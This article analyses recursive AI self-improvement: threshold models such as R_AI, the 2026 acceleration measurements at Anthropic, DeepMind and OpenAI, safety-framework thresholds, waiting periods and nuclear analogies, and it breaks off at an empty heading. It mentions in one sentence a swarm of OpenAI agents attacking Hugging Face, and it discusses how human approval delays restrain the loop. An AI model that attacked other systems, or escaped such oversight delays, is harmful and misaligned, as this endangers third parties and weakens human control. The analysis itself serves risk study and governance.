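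The loop of AI improving AI was probably not sustaining itself by the middle of 2026, but the evidence for that is thin. The trend toward a self-sustaining loop is clearer. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### Shortages of computing power, data and judgement

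Each of these elasticities can fall if AI makes one input to research abundant while another stays scarce. The most likely shortage is computing power for experiments, since experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. Ho and Whitfill consider a moderate case in which research effort depends two-thirds on computing power and one-third on labour. With computing power fixed, eight times as many researchers would produce only twice the research effort. This assumption cuts all their estimates of r to a third, which puts them all below 1. If progress needed labour and computing power in nearly fixed proportions, the explosion would fail no matter how large r was.

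Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from leading labs to test which case is closer to the truth. Labs could readily substitute labour for computing power in one version of their model, but not in another that assumes useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Nobody yet knows whether small experiments are a good enough guide to what works in large models.

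Computing power for final training runs could also be a limit. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithms have improved much more for large training runs than for small ones. If that is a general rule, better algorithms will achieve little until labs have more chips to run them on. But labs may have found algorithms that favor large runs because they expected to have more chips each year. If their supply were fixed, they would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs.

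Researchers also disagree about how much data constrains progress. Beren Millidge argues that most of what is called algorithmic progress is really improvement in data. Labs can benefit from filtering out bad text only once, though AI systems might help produce new training exercises. Others have found that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from existing data, in which case data would be less of a constraint.

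Human judgement may be the hardest of these to replace. AI agents could take over research tasks whose results a computer can check, such as making a program run faster, and still be poor at choosing which ideas deserve a large experiment. Suppose that two processes each use half the computation needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient would cut the total by 45%, and eliminating its computation entirely would cut the total by only half. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls on the part that AI can't improve. They also think that an acceleration could be narrow, with rapid gains in programming and mathematics and little effect on the wider economy.

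AI could also help relieve the shortage of chips. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips, and it may eventually help design and manufacture them. Forethought puts the chance of an acceleration at about 75% if AI automates chip design as well as software research, and at about 90% if it also automates chip production. Those loops are slower because building a chip factory takes years, whereas training a new model took about three months in early 2025.

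### R_AI and the quiet period

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, found a closely related threshold and also asked how quickly anyone would notice that a lab had crossed it. His recursive reproduction number is

R_AI = χa / σ

The gain *a* is how much a small increase in AI's research ability would raise later research productivity if nothing got in the way. The closure χ (chi), between 0 and 1, is the share of that gain that reaches the next system after testing, training and deployment. The hardening σ (sigma) is the rate at which progress gets harder as capability increases.

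Suppose a small step in capability could raise research productivity by 3%, but only half of that gain survives, and the same step makes further progress 2% harder. R_AI is then 0.5 × 3 / 2 = 0.75. If the lab gets better at checking and adopting its AI systems' work, so that 80% of the gain survives, R_AI rises to 1.2. The lab has then crossed the threshold with the same models, and its staff may still be reviewing everything the AI produces. A government that watched only for a certain level of machine intelligence would miss this change.

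To see what happens near the threshold, imagine that a lab gets slightly ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Because it is ahead, it faces harder problems, which erode its lead. But after a delay τ (tau), which is the generation time of the loop, its better AI adds to the lead. If R_AI is above 1, the additions win and the lead grows exponentially. Close to the threshold, its growth rate λ (lambda) is about

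λ ≈ vσ(R_AI − 1) / (1 + vσ × R_AI × τ)

where v is the speed at which capability is advancing, so vσ is the yearly rate at which the problems get harder. With vσ = 1 per year, R_AI = 1.1 and a generation time of half a year,

λ ≈ 0.1 / (1 + 0.55) ≈ 0.065 per year

The lead doubles in about 11 years (ln 2 / 0.065). In the first year it grows by less than 7%, which would be very hard to distinguish from ordinary progress even though the lab has passed the threshold.

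Shorter cycles make the acceleration visible sooner, by an amount that depends on the pace of the research. The table gives the doubling time of the lead at R_AI = 1.1.

| Generation time | vσ = 1 per year | vσ = 10 per year | Limit for very fast research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 15 years | 8.3 years | 7.3 years |
| 6 months | 11 years | 4.5 years | 3.6 years |
| 3 months | 8.8 years | 2.6 years | 1.8 years |
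| 1 month | 7.6 years | 1.3 years | 7 months |

When research is slow, the doubling time is at least about seven years, even if the cycle is instant. The generation time τ matters most when research is fast, and in the limit of fast research the growth rate λ equals ln(R_AI) / τ. The doubling time is then the same as for an epidemic with that reproduction number and generation time.

The quiet period could also be short, because R_AI could rise above 1.1. At an R_AI of 2, with vσ = 1 and half-year cycles, Burtsev's full equation gives a doubling time of 1.3 years.

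Rapid progress does not prove that a lab has crossed the threshold of R_AI = 1. In Burtsev's basic model, hiring more researchers or buying more chips speeds up progress by increasing v, but does not change R_AI.

Burtsev also simulated how feedback might change when artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence arrive. He places AGI halfway to the limit of the current research approach and superintelligence 80% of the way there. He set the speed of research so that AGI would take 24 years without feedback. The peak values of R_AI below follow from his formula.

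| Gain a | Peak R_AI | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21 | 74 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 13 | 25 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

No data yet constrain most of these inputs, so the dates are not forecasts. In the third row, R_AI barely exceeds 1 and falls back below it well before AGI, yet AGI arrives 11 years earlier than without feedback. Feedback somewhat below the threshold can also bring the dates forward considerably, so crossing the threshold makes less difference than the name suggests.

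R_AI eventually falls in every row because problems get harder without limit as the research approach nears exhaustion. A new approach could raise R_AI again.

Measuring one company at a time could also miss the threshold. Suppose two labs each have an R_AI of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other lab's work through published papers, shared tools or staff who change jobs. An improvement that both labs share then produces 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 times as much in the next generation. Together the two labs are above the threshold, though neither would be on its own.

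### Ord on generation time

Many models of an intelligence explosion treat improvement as continuous. In the simplest ones, if returns are high enough, capability reaches infinity on a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Few if any researchers who use these models expect this to happen literally, but they think the curve might fit actual growth for a while before something stops that growth.

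The philosopher Toby Ord objects in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that AI improves in steps, and each step takes time. If every step takes at least a month, only a finite number can happen before any given date. Each step adds a finite amount, so capability on that date is still finite, however large the gains become.

A singularity therefore needs generation times that shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite time. If the first generation takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into four years. But if they take 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year and so on, the total time grows without limit and there is no singularity. The size of the gains matters less, because even gains that shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up to infinity over infinitely many generations.

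Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. Training a model and running experiments take time, and the loops that take only seconds improve a small part of the system. Progress would more likely speed up while generation times fell, then continue exponentially at a faster rate once they reached their minimum.

This is only mildly reassuring. If each generation doubled capability, capability would grow 16-fold in a year at three months per generation, and about 4,000-fold at one month per generation. Ord warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up, with no explosion, would fit a decade of progress into each year.

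He also argues that local measurements can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. Whether one happens depends on the whole future course of the returns and the generation times, and a lab can measure only their past values. Suppose that capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and that this pattern continues. Capability after t months is then about e^(0.05t²), which grows faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity, even though the first months look like the start of an explosion. Weak returns today could also give way to stronger ones later.

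### What could be measured

Cunningham and colleagues are more optimistic about measurement. They consider estimating p / (1 − d) × u × c, and extrapolating when it might exceed 1, arguably the most important empirical task in the field. They disagree with Ord less than it seems, because their condition concerns whether progress is accelerating now, while his argument mainly concerns how far an acceleration would go. They acknowledge that the elasticities may change, and he accepts an elasticity above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as limited evidence against. Ord's argument is a good reason not to treat 9% as sufficient reassurance about the next generation of models. It is a much weaker reason to ignore a measurement above 15%, because an acceleration that eventually stalls could still be dangerous.

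Ord also points out that the scale used to measure intelligence is partly arbitrary. The standard rating for chess programs has risen roughly in a straight line, while their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially, though both describe the same progress. Cunningham and colleagues largely avoid this problem because capability enters their product once as an output and once as an input, so stretching the scale raises one elasticity and lowers the other by the same factor. A different index would change both the 15% and the 9% but not the ratio between them.

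Ho and Whitfill want labs to publish how much computing power they use for training and how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI. A cheap supplement would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. Ho and Whitfill would prefer experiments that randomly assign computing budgets to researchers.

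Burtsev would track three quantities in the loop of AI improving AI over successive generations: how much each gain in AI research ability raises later productivity, how much of that reaches the next system, and how quickly the problems get harder. He thinks changes in them might reveal an acceleration before its most visible phase. This is plausible, but it would be difficult to measure them precisely enough. In his equation, an R_AI of 1.1 differs from 0.9 by about 20%, while the published estimates of r alone differ by a factor of nine.

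Ord suggests requiring leading labs to report their generation times, both for the main stage of training and for the reinforcement learning that follows it. These would be the easiest figures to collect, since a lab knows when each training run began and ended. Both threshold conditions also depend on how much more capable AI affects research productivity, which is the hardest figure to obtain.

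## Measurements of AI research speed and early precautions, 2026

Companies rarely publish data on how much AI speeds up their research, but Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all did so between June and December 2026. Their figures range from no significant speed-up to a sevenfold one, mainly because the companies measured different things. In the same months, companies began to propose precautions and Anthropic adopted a few, although nobody had shown that the feedback loop between AI and AI research was sustaining itself.

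### Code written by Claude

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026. The share had been in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

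Anthropic called the eightfold increase in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Some of the new code does jobs that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce one type of error, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Faster coding also made human code review the bottleneck.

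Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, calculated how much a researcher's total output would rise if they produced eight times as much code. Output more than doubled in every economic model he tried, though others at METR disagree with him. He assumed a line of code was worth as much as before 2025. That is doubtful, since many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was still worse than human code in late 2025 and only about equal by mid-2026.

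In March, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with its best model than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times, and Cunningham and colleagues based their estimate of 9% per index point on this figure. Such surveys are weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February and found that the report's staff survey provided little information about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse.

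Anthropic's tests of Claude on fixed tasks give a better idea of which parts of research AI has sped up. In one test, the company gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run faster. The average speedup was about 3 times in May 2025 and 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

To test judgement, Anthropic picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn and had Claude propose the next step instead. A separate Claude, which could see how the work eventually turned out, preferred the AI's proposal to the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model in November 2025 and 64% for the best in April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the AI's proposal only about 20% of the time. AI had become far better than people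 at reaching some goals that others had set, but a researcher who was working well still usually chose a better next step.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October, a METR team worked at Anthropic to estimate how much faster the company was improving its models. The team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, interviewed about fifteen staff and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It published its conclusions on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times.

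*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the calculation. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and METR could include models that the company had never released, dating them by when most employees could first use them. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The 95% range was 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how difficulty varies among the tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4.

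Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic had made a single leap with its Mythos model and otherwise kept to its old pace. The unreleased internal models make that argument hard to maintain. They also show how long outsiders can take to detect progress, because a lab can use a model in research on its successor before the public knows the model exists.

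METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration. It thought causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If so, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help.

The blogger nostalgebraist doubts that explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024. OpenAI's scores also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Nobody credited AI coding agents then, because they weren't good enough. Anthropic's scores sped up in a similar way about a year later, so it may have adopted the same technique later. The lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers fits this account fairly well. METR's finding that the faster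 pace lasted doesn't count against it, since OpenAI's faster pace lasted too.

Outsiders can't examine METR's reasons for the 80%, which might settle the matter. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details could show other labs how to go faster. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities.

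In August, before METR had finished, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in the private version of the same report that it had plausibly passed that mark, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much faster algorithms must have been improving to produce the doubling. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes from computing power and better algorithms, and only algorithmic improvement had sped up. If algorithms had supplied half of the earlier progress, they would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If they had supplied two-thirds, 2.5 times as fast would be enough. Cotra allowed for a range of 2 to 3 times.

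Better algorithms require both researchers and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and AI speeds up only the researchers, making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times faster requires speeding up the researchers' work by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raised this to perhaps 10 times because ideas get harder to find.

Her figure is close to the average twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in October in informal polls held on the company's chat system. The match depends on the weights she assumed, which weakens it as support. If researchers' labour counted for one-third instead of half, as in Ho and Whitfill's moderate case, the gain would have to be 8 to 27 times even if ideas got no harder to find.

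### Steady progress at Google DeepMind

In October Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, though one model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. The company attributed that score to more computing power and organisational investment.

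On 29 November The News International published an interview in which Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. This could be true even if ideas keep getting harder to find. A lab would then need more research effort each year to keep up a steady pace, and AI may be supplying the extra effort. But "recursive self-improvement" can mean anything from AI that writes code to AI that designs its successor, and he gave no measurement.

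### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Labs train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining it learns to predict text, and in reinforcement learning it practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI reports this loss as the logarithm of perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among at each step.

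OpenAI published its record in November, and Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed it for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the break and 14% after it.

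In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks ordinary human research could explain most of this. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. A model finished around March 2026 then combined two years of accumulated ideas, and the company followed it with larger models on computing power it already had. This is a serious alternative, but a backlog of ideas can be used up only once, so gw's explanation will become much less plausible if the loss keeps falling at the new rate through 2027.

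### Why the figures disagree

| Company | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Code merged per engineer, compared with 2024 | 8 times as much |
| Anthropic | Staff's own estimates of their output, compared with no AI | 4 times in March, 12 times in October |
| Anthropic | Rise of the benchmark index after October 2025 | 1.9 times as fast |
| All developers | Rise of the benchmark index after October 2025 | 1.4 times as fast |
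| Google DeepMind | Rise of the internal capability index | No significant change |
| OpenAI | Fall of pretraining loss after February 2026 | 7.1 times as fast |

Writing code faster doesn't necessarily speed up AI research by the same amount. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas. But an experiment that someone sets up in an afternoon still has to wait for computing power, and most ideas fail. A lab could well write eight times as much code yet improve its models only twice as fast, or no faster.

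Loss and benchmark scores both describe finished models, but loss covers only pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had about the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. A lab can therefore raise its models' scores without reducing their pretraining loss.

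The reverse happened at OpenAI in 2026, when the loss broke from its trend but the benchmark indices did not. METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If so, a model that is much better at predicting text might score only a little higher on the benchmarks. The benchmarks are also becoming less useful. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

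Even if METR's estimate of a doubling is right, Anthropic's loop may not be sustaining itself. AI might have raised the company's speed once without continuing to increase it, and one comparison of two periods can't show whether the speed is still rising. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Forecasters had also expected a smaller increase. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

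### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026 has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra summarises it, the threshold is met if the company observes or expects capabilities advancing twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. When it filed to sell shares to the public, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

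Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the company's models had crossed it by mid-July, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. One reason to wait before calling the threshold crossed is that METR measured the doubling from a period when Anthropic may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's fastest earlier rate was 20% higher than its rate in that period, the factor falls from 1.9 to about 1.6.

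Published estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, with the threshold of 2 in the middle, so a company that waits for certainty could be well past the threshold before it acts. The phrase "observe or expect" lets Anthropic act on a projection, and the word "plausibly" means it doesn't have to prove the cause.

OpenAI set a much higher threshold in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the top level for self-improvement if it can do the work of a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a model generation's worth of progress in one-fifth of the time needed in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. A model can meet the speed criterion only after months of very fast progress, so that criterion works poorly as an early warning.

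### Calls for a joint slowdown

In its June article, Anthropic also argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI. It expected to slow or pause its own development if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Anthropic wrote that the conditions for this were not yet in place. Several labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, with agreement on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Compliance would also be hard to verify because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

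Anthropic has a commercial interest in the claim that its products will soon build their own successors. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) pointed out that the company was preparing to sell shares when it made the call. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick detected "some marketing" in the article, along with "a lot of very sincere beliefs", and also mentions very large investments in start-ups working on self-improvement. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to discount its own surveys. There is less reason to discount METR's assessment, which was less reassuring than what Anthropic had told the public in August.

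In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build its next generation. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He proposed that labs give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, that companies in democracies agree to limit the rate of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access.

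Amodei warned that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support, and he asked the government for a narrow exemption for talks about safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work need not wait for one. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounts to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). A joint slowdown is awkward even for companies that want one, because antitrust law is normally meant to prevent competitors from agreeing to hold back a product, whatever their motive.

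OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs set common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and that none cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Each lab could adopt the proposal separately. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki explaining that he published OpenAI's record to start the process, even though it gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position.

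Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's loss curve. He thinks loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as a limit. According to Lorica, labs held at a given loss would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. They could also find better ways to train while they waited, then advance quickly once the limit rose. A limit on loss alone would have treated GPT-4o and o3 as equally capable.

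### Anthropic's 14-day waiting period

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier of capabilities before using it for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the commitment in full. Under this wording, Anthropic can still use the new model for safety research and older models to work on the next one.

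The wait is a small version of a rule that Amodei wants in law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlines legislation that would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and require risk assessment, auditing and embedded evaluators. The legal wait would be 60 to 90 days (Parekh, *AI*, 2026). Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026).

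Nobody outside Anthropic currently enforces the wait. The company adopted it voluntarily, as an experiment, and could presumably end it voluntarily too. Under Amodei's September plan, embedded evaluators would verify a company's commitments, so they could report a breach but not stop one.

The effect of a wait depends on the generation time. The table shows how much a wait would slow the succession of models if a lab couldn't start on the next generation until the wait was over.

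| Generation time without a wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 13% slower | 40% slower | 50% slower |
| 30 days | 32% slower | 67% slower | 75% slower |
| 7 days | 67% slower | 90% slower | 93% slower |

These are upper limits, because older models and human researchers keep working during the wait. A 14-day wait makes little difference when a new generation arrives every three months. It would matter much more if generations became very short, because it would limit the lab to 26 a year however fast it could train. A 90-day wait would limit it to four. Neither wait would slow loops that don't need a new model, such as improvements to the software around an existing one.

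The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considers the offer hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability, so six 14-day waits would gain 84 days. On the same assumption, the waits Amodei proposes for the law would gain 12 to 18 months, so Häggström's argument is much stronger against the 14-day wait than against the principle of waiting. Häggström wants development to stop, whereas Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable.

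Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay is three times as long as the waiting period and holds back all work that depends on the new model. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if safety and security had not improved enough by January. Staff who moved to security work during the delay helped find and fix more than 18,000 problems in Anthropic's internal systems.

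## What nuclear safety can and cannot teach about AI feedback loops

Anthropic's 14-day wait lengthens the cycle from one AI model to the next, similar to how delayed neutrons lengthen the average time between neutron generations in a reactor. Writers on AI risk have made nuclear comparisons for years. Some use Fermi's pile to argue that nobody understands AI well enough to build it safely. Others use delayed neutrons to argue that people can control AI only while its development cycle stays slow.

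### Fermi's knowledge and AI's delays

The companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that nobody can model AI even a fraction as well as Fermi understood chain reactions. It includes an invented dialogue about people who build a nuclear pile, brick by brick, without knowing any nuclear physics. One character says the pile must be safe because every such process reaches a limit. The other answers that the limit may be high enough to kill everyone nearby. When the first objects that scientists can't agree where the danger starts, the second replies that this is a reason to stop stacking.

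The point about limits is sound, but the point about disagreement is weaker for AI than for uranium. Fermi knew from physics that a threshold existed and only had to find where it was. Some models of AI research have a threshold ahead, while in others progress fizzles out. Fermi's knowledge was also less exact than the website implies, because his early estimates of k were off by several times the amount by which the finished pile's k exceeded 1. He used the theory to decide what to measure, and stayed safe by relying on those measurements.

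Pesce (2026) argues in *Delayed Neutrons* that delays currently keep AI slow enough for institutions to respond. Training a model takes months, building a chip factory takes three to four years, and building its power supply takes longer. Rules that require a person's approval, for example before anyone loosens a test, slow the cycle further. But people can remove these delays, while nature fixes the share of delayed neutrons in a reactor. Researchers are working on systems that improve while in use, which would eliminate the months of training, and competition rewards companies that drop the approvals.

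The physics also suggests which delays matter. Late neutrons slow a reactor only while the prompt ones can't sustain the reaction by themselves. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that AI research has a fast loop that takes one day, such as improving the software around a model, and a slow loop that takes 180 days, such as training a new one. If research is fast enough for the length of the cycle to be the main limit, the growth rate λ satisfies

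R_fast × e^(−λ × 1 day) + R_slow × e^(−λ × 180 days) = 1

With R_AI at 1.1, a lab's lead doubles in about a year and a half if the fast loop contributes 0.6 and the slow one 0.5, but in two weeks if they contribute 1.05 and 0.05. Long training runs would give no protection in the second case, so a lab that relies on them should measure its fast loops separately.

Pesce wants insurers to preserve the delays, because insurers can change premiums faster than legislatures can change laws. An insurer would ask how many months pass between generations of a system and how many people must approve each new one. It would refuse to cover a system that retrained continuously with no approvals. Pesce concedes that insurers have no loss history for AI systems that fail together, and that governments insure themselves. Nuclear power had a similar problem in the 1950s, when American companies would not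 build reactors because the damage from one accident could exceed any available insurance. In 1957, Congress added government indemnity on top of private insurance. Insurance is therefore more promising for ordinary AI accidents than for a runaway feedback loop, whose losses no insurer could pay.

### What a pile does not show about AI

Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, warns against confusing two sudden changes. One happens when a pile of fissile material reaches critical mass and goes from nearly inert to highly reactive. The other was the jump in explosive power between 1940, when nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, and 1945, when the best was 4,500 times as effective. Critical mass explains very little of that jump, which came from replacing chemical energy with nuclear energy, with no source of intermediate strength between them. Grace sees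 no obvious equivalent in AI, so the abrupt arrival of nuclear weapons is not evidence that AI will arrive as abruptly.

Even a single pile is weaker evidence for abrupt growth than it seems. At k = 1.0006, Fermi's pile doubled its power every minute or two because an average neutron generation lasted a fraction of a second. If each generation lasted half a year, power would take nearly 600 years to double at the same k.

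Critics also object that a pile has two variables, while the simplest models of AI have one. In a pile, the neutrons multiply, but the uranium and graphite determine k. More neutrons do not raise k, and in a well-designed reactor the heat they produce lowers it. In the simplest AI models, intelligence grows and also determines its own growth rate. Fire may be a closer comparison, because burning produces the heat that sustains it.

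This objection is correct, and it means the threshold is harder to stay below. Fermi's pile could not go critical overnight unless someone added a layer or removed the cadmium. In the scenario where Burtsev sets the gain at 3, R_AI starts at 0.75 and passes 1 about a fifth of the way to AGI, simply because more of the AI's work reaches the next system as capability rises. R_AI falls below 1 again about three-fifths of the way there, as the problems get harder.

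A new research approach could then reverse the fall in R_AI. If it raised the current approach's limit by a fifth when the lab was 70% of the way to AGI, R_AI would jump from 0.95 to 1.24 under the same formula. Unlike Fermi, who could look for a fixed layer, an AI lab would have to keep looking because its threshold moves.

### A warning below the threshold

Fermi located the critical layer by watching the readings from a steady neutron source grow. Burtsev's equation for small changes implies a counterpart in AI. Let ξ be a lab's lead over where it would otherwise have been. Harder problems shrink the lead at the rate vσξ, and better AI adds to it at the rate vgξ, where g = χa is the part of the gain that reaches the next system.

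Now add a steady boost s from outside the loop, such as a team whose work doesn't depend on AI. If the loop is below the threshold, the lead grows until the gains and losses balance:

s + vgξ = vσξ

The delay τ drops out, because a lead that has settled is the same from one cycle to the next. Solving for ξ, with R_AI = g / σ, gives

ξ = (s / vσ) × 1 / (1 − R_AI)

The first factor is the lead that the boost would produce without feedback. The second is the amplification, which has the same form as the reactor's M = 1 / (1 − k). The amplification is 2 when R_AI is 0.5 and 10 when R_AI is 0.9. In principle, a lab could plot the inverse of the amplification over time and extend the line to zero, as Fermi did with his layers.

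In practice the lead would settle far too slowly. With vσ = 1 per year and half-year cycles, the lead takes about 2.5 years to get most of the way to its final value when R_AI is 0.5, and about 15 years when R_AI is 0.9. Even with research ten times as fast, it still takes almost six years when R_AI is 0.9. By then the lab would have replaced its models many times, and R_AI would have changed. Fermi's pile, by contrast, had settled long before he collected the foil each morning. A lab also has no copy of itself without the boost to compare against, so it would have to estimate how much progress it would have made.

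Measuring each link in the loop separately is more practical, but the least is known about the most important link. Cunningham and colleagues have "almost no evidence" for how strongly more capable AI raises research effort, so their comparison relied on a staff survey. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. Outsiders have even less to work with because of Anthropic's redactions. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) notes that METR attached "substantial uncertainty" to its 80% figure.

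Anthropic's waiting period could provide some of the missing data. The company will have a new model for 14 days before using it to improve future ones. If the model scores five points higher on the capabilities index, research productivity should rise by about 54% if each point raises it by 9%, and should double if each point raises it by 15%. Those outcomes differ enough that a company with hundreds of researchers might be able to distinguish them. However, two weeks is short for research, and people need time to learn to use a new model. Giving it to a random half of the teams first would make the comparison more reliable.

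### A margin for error

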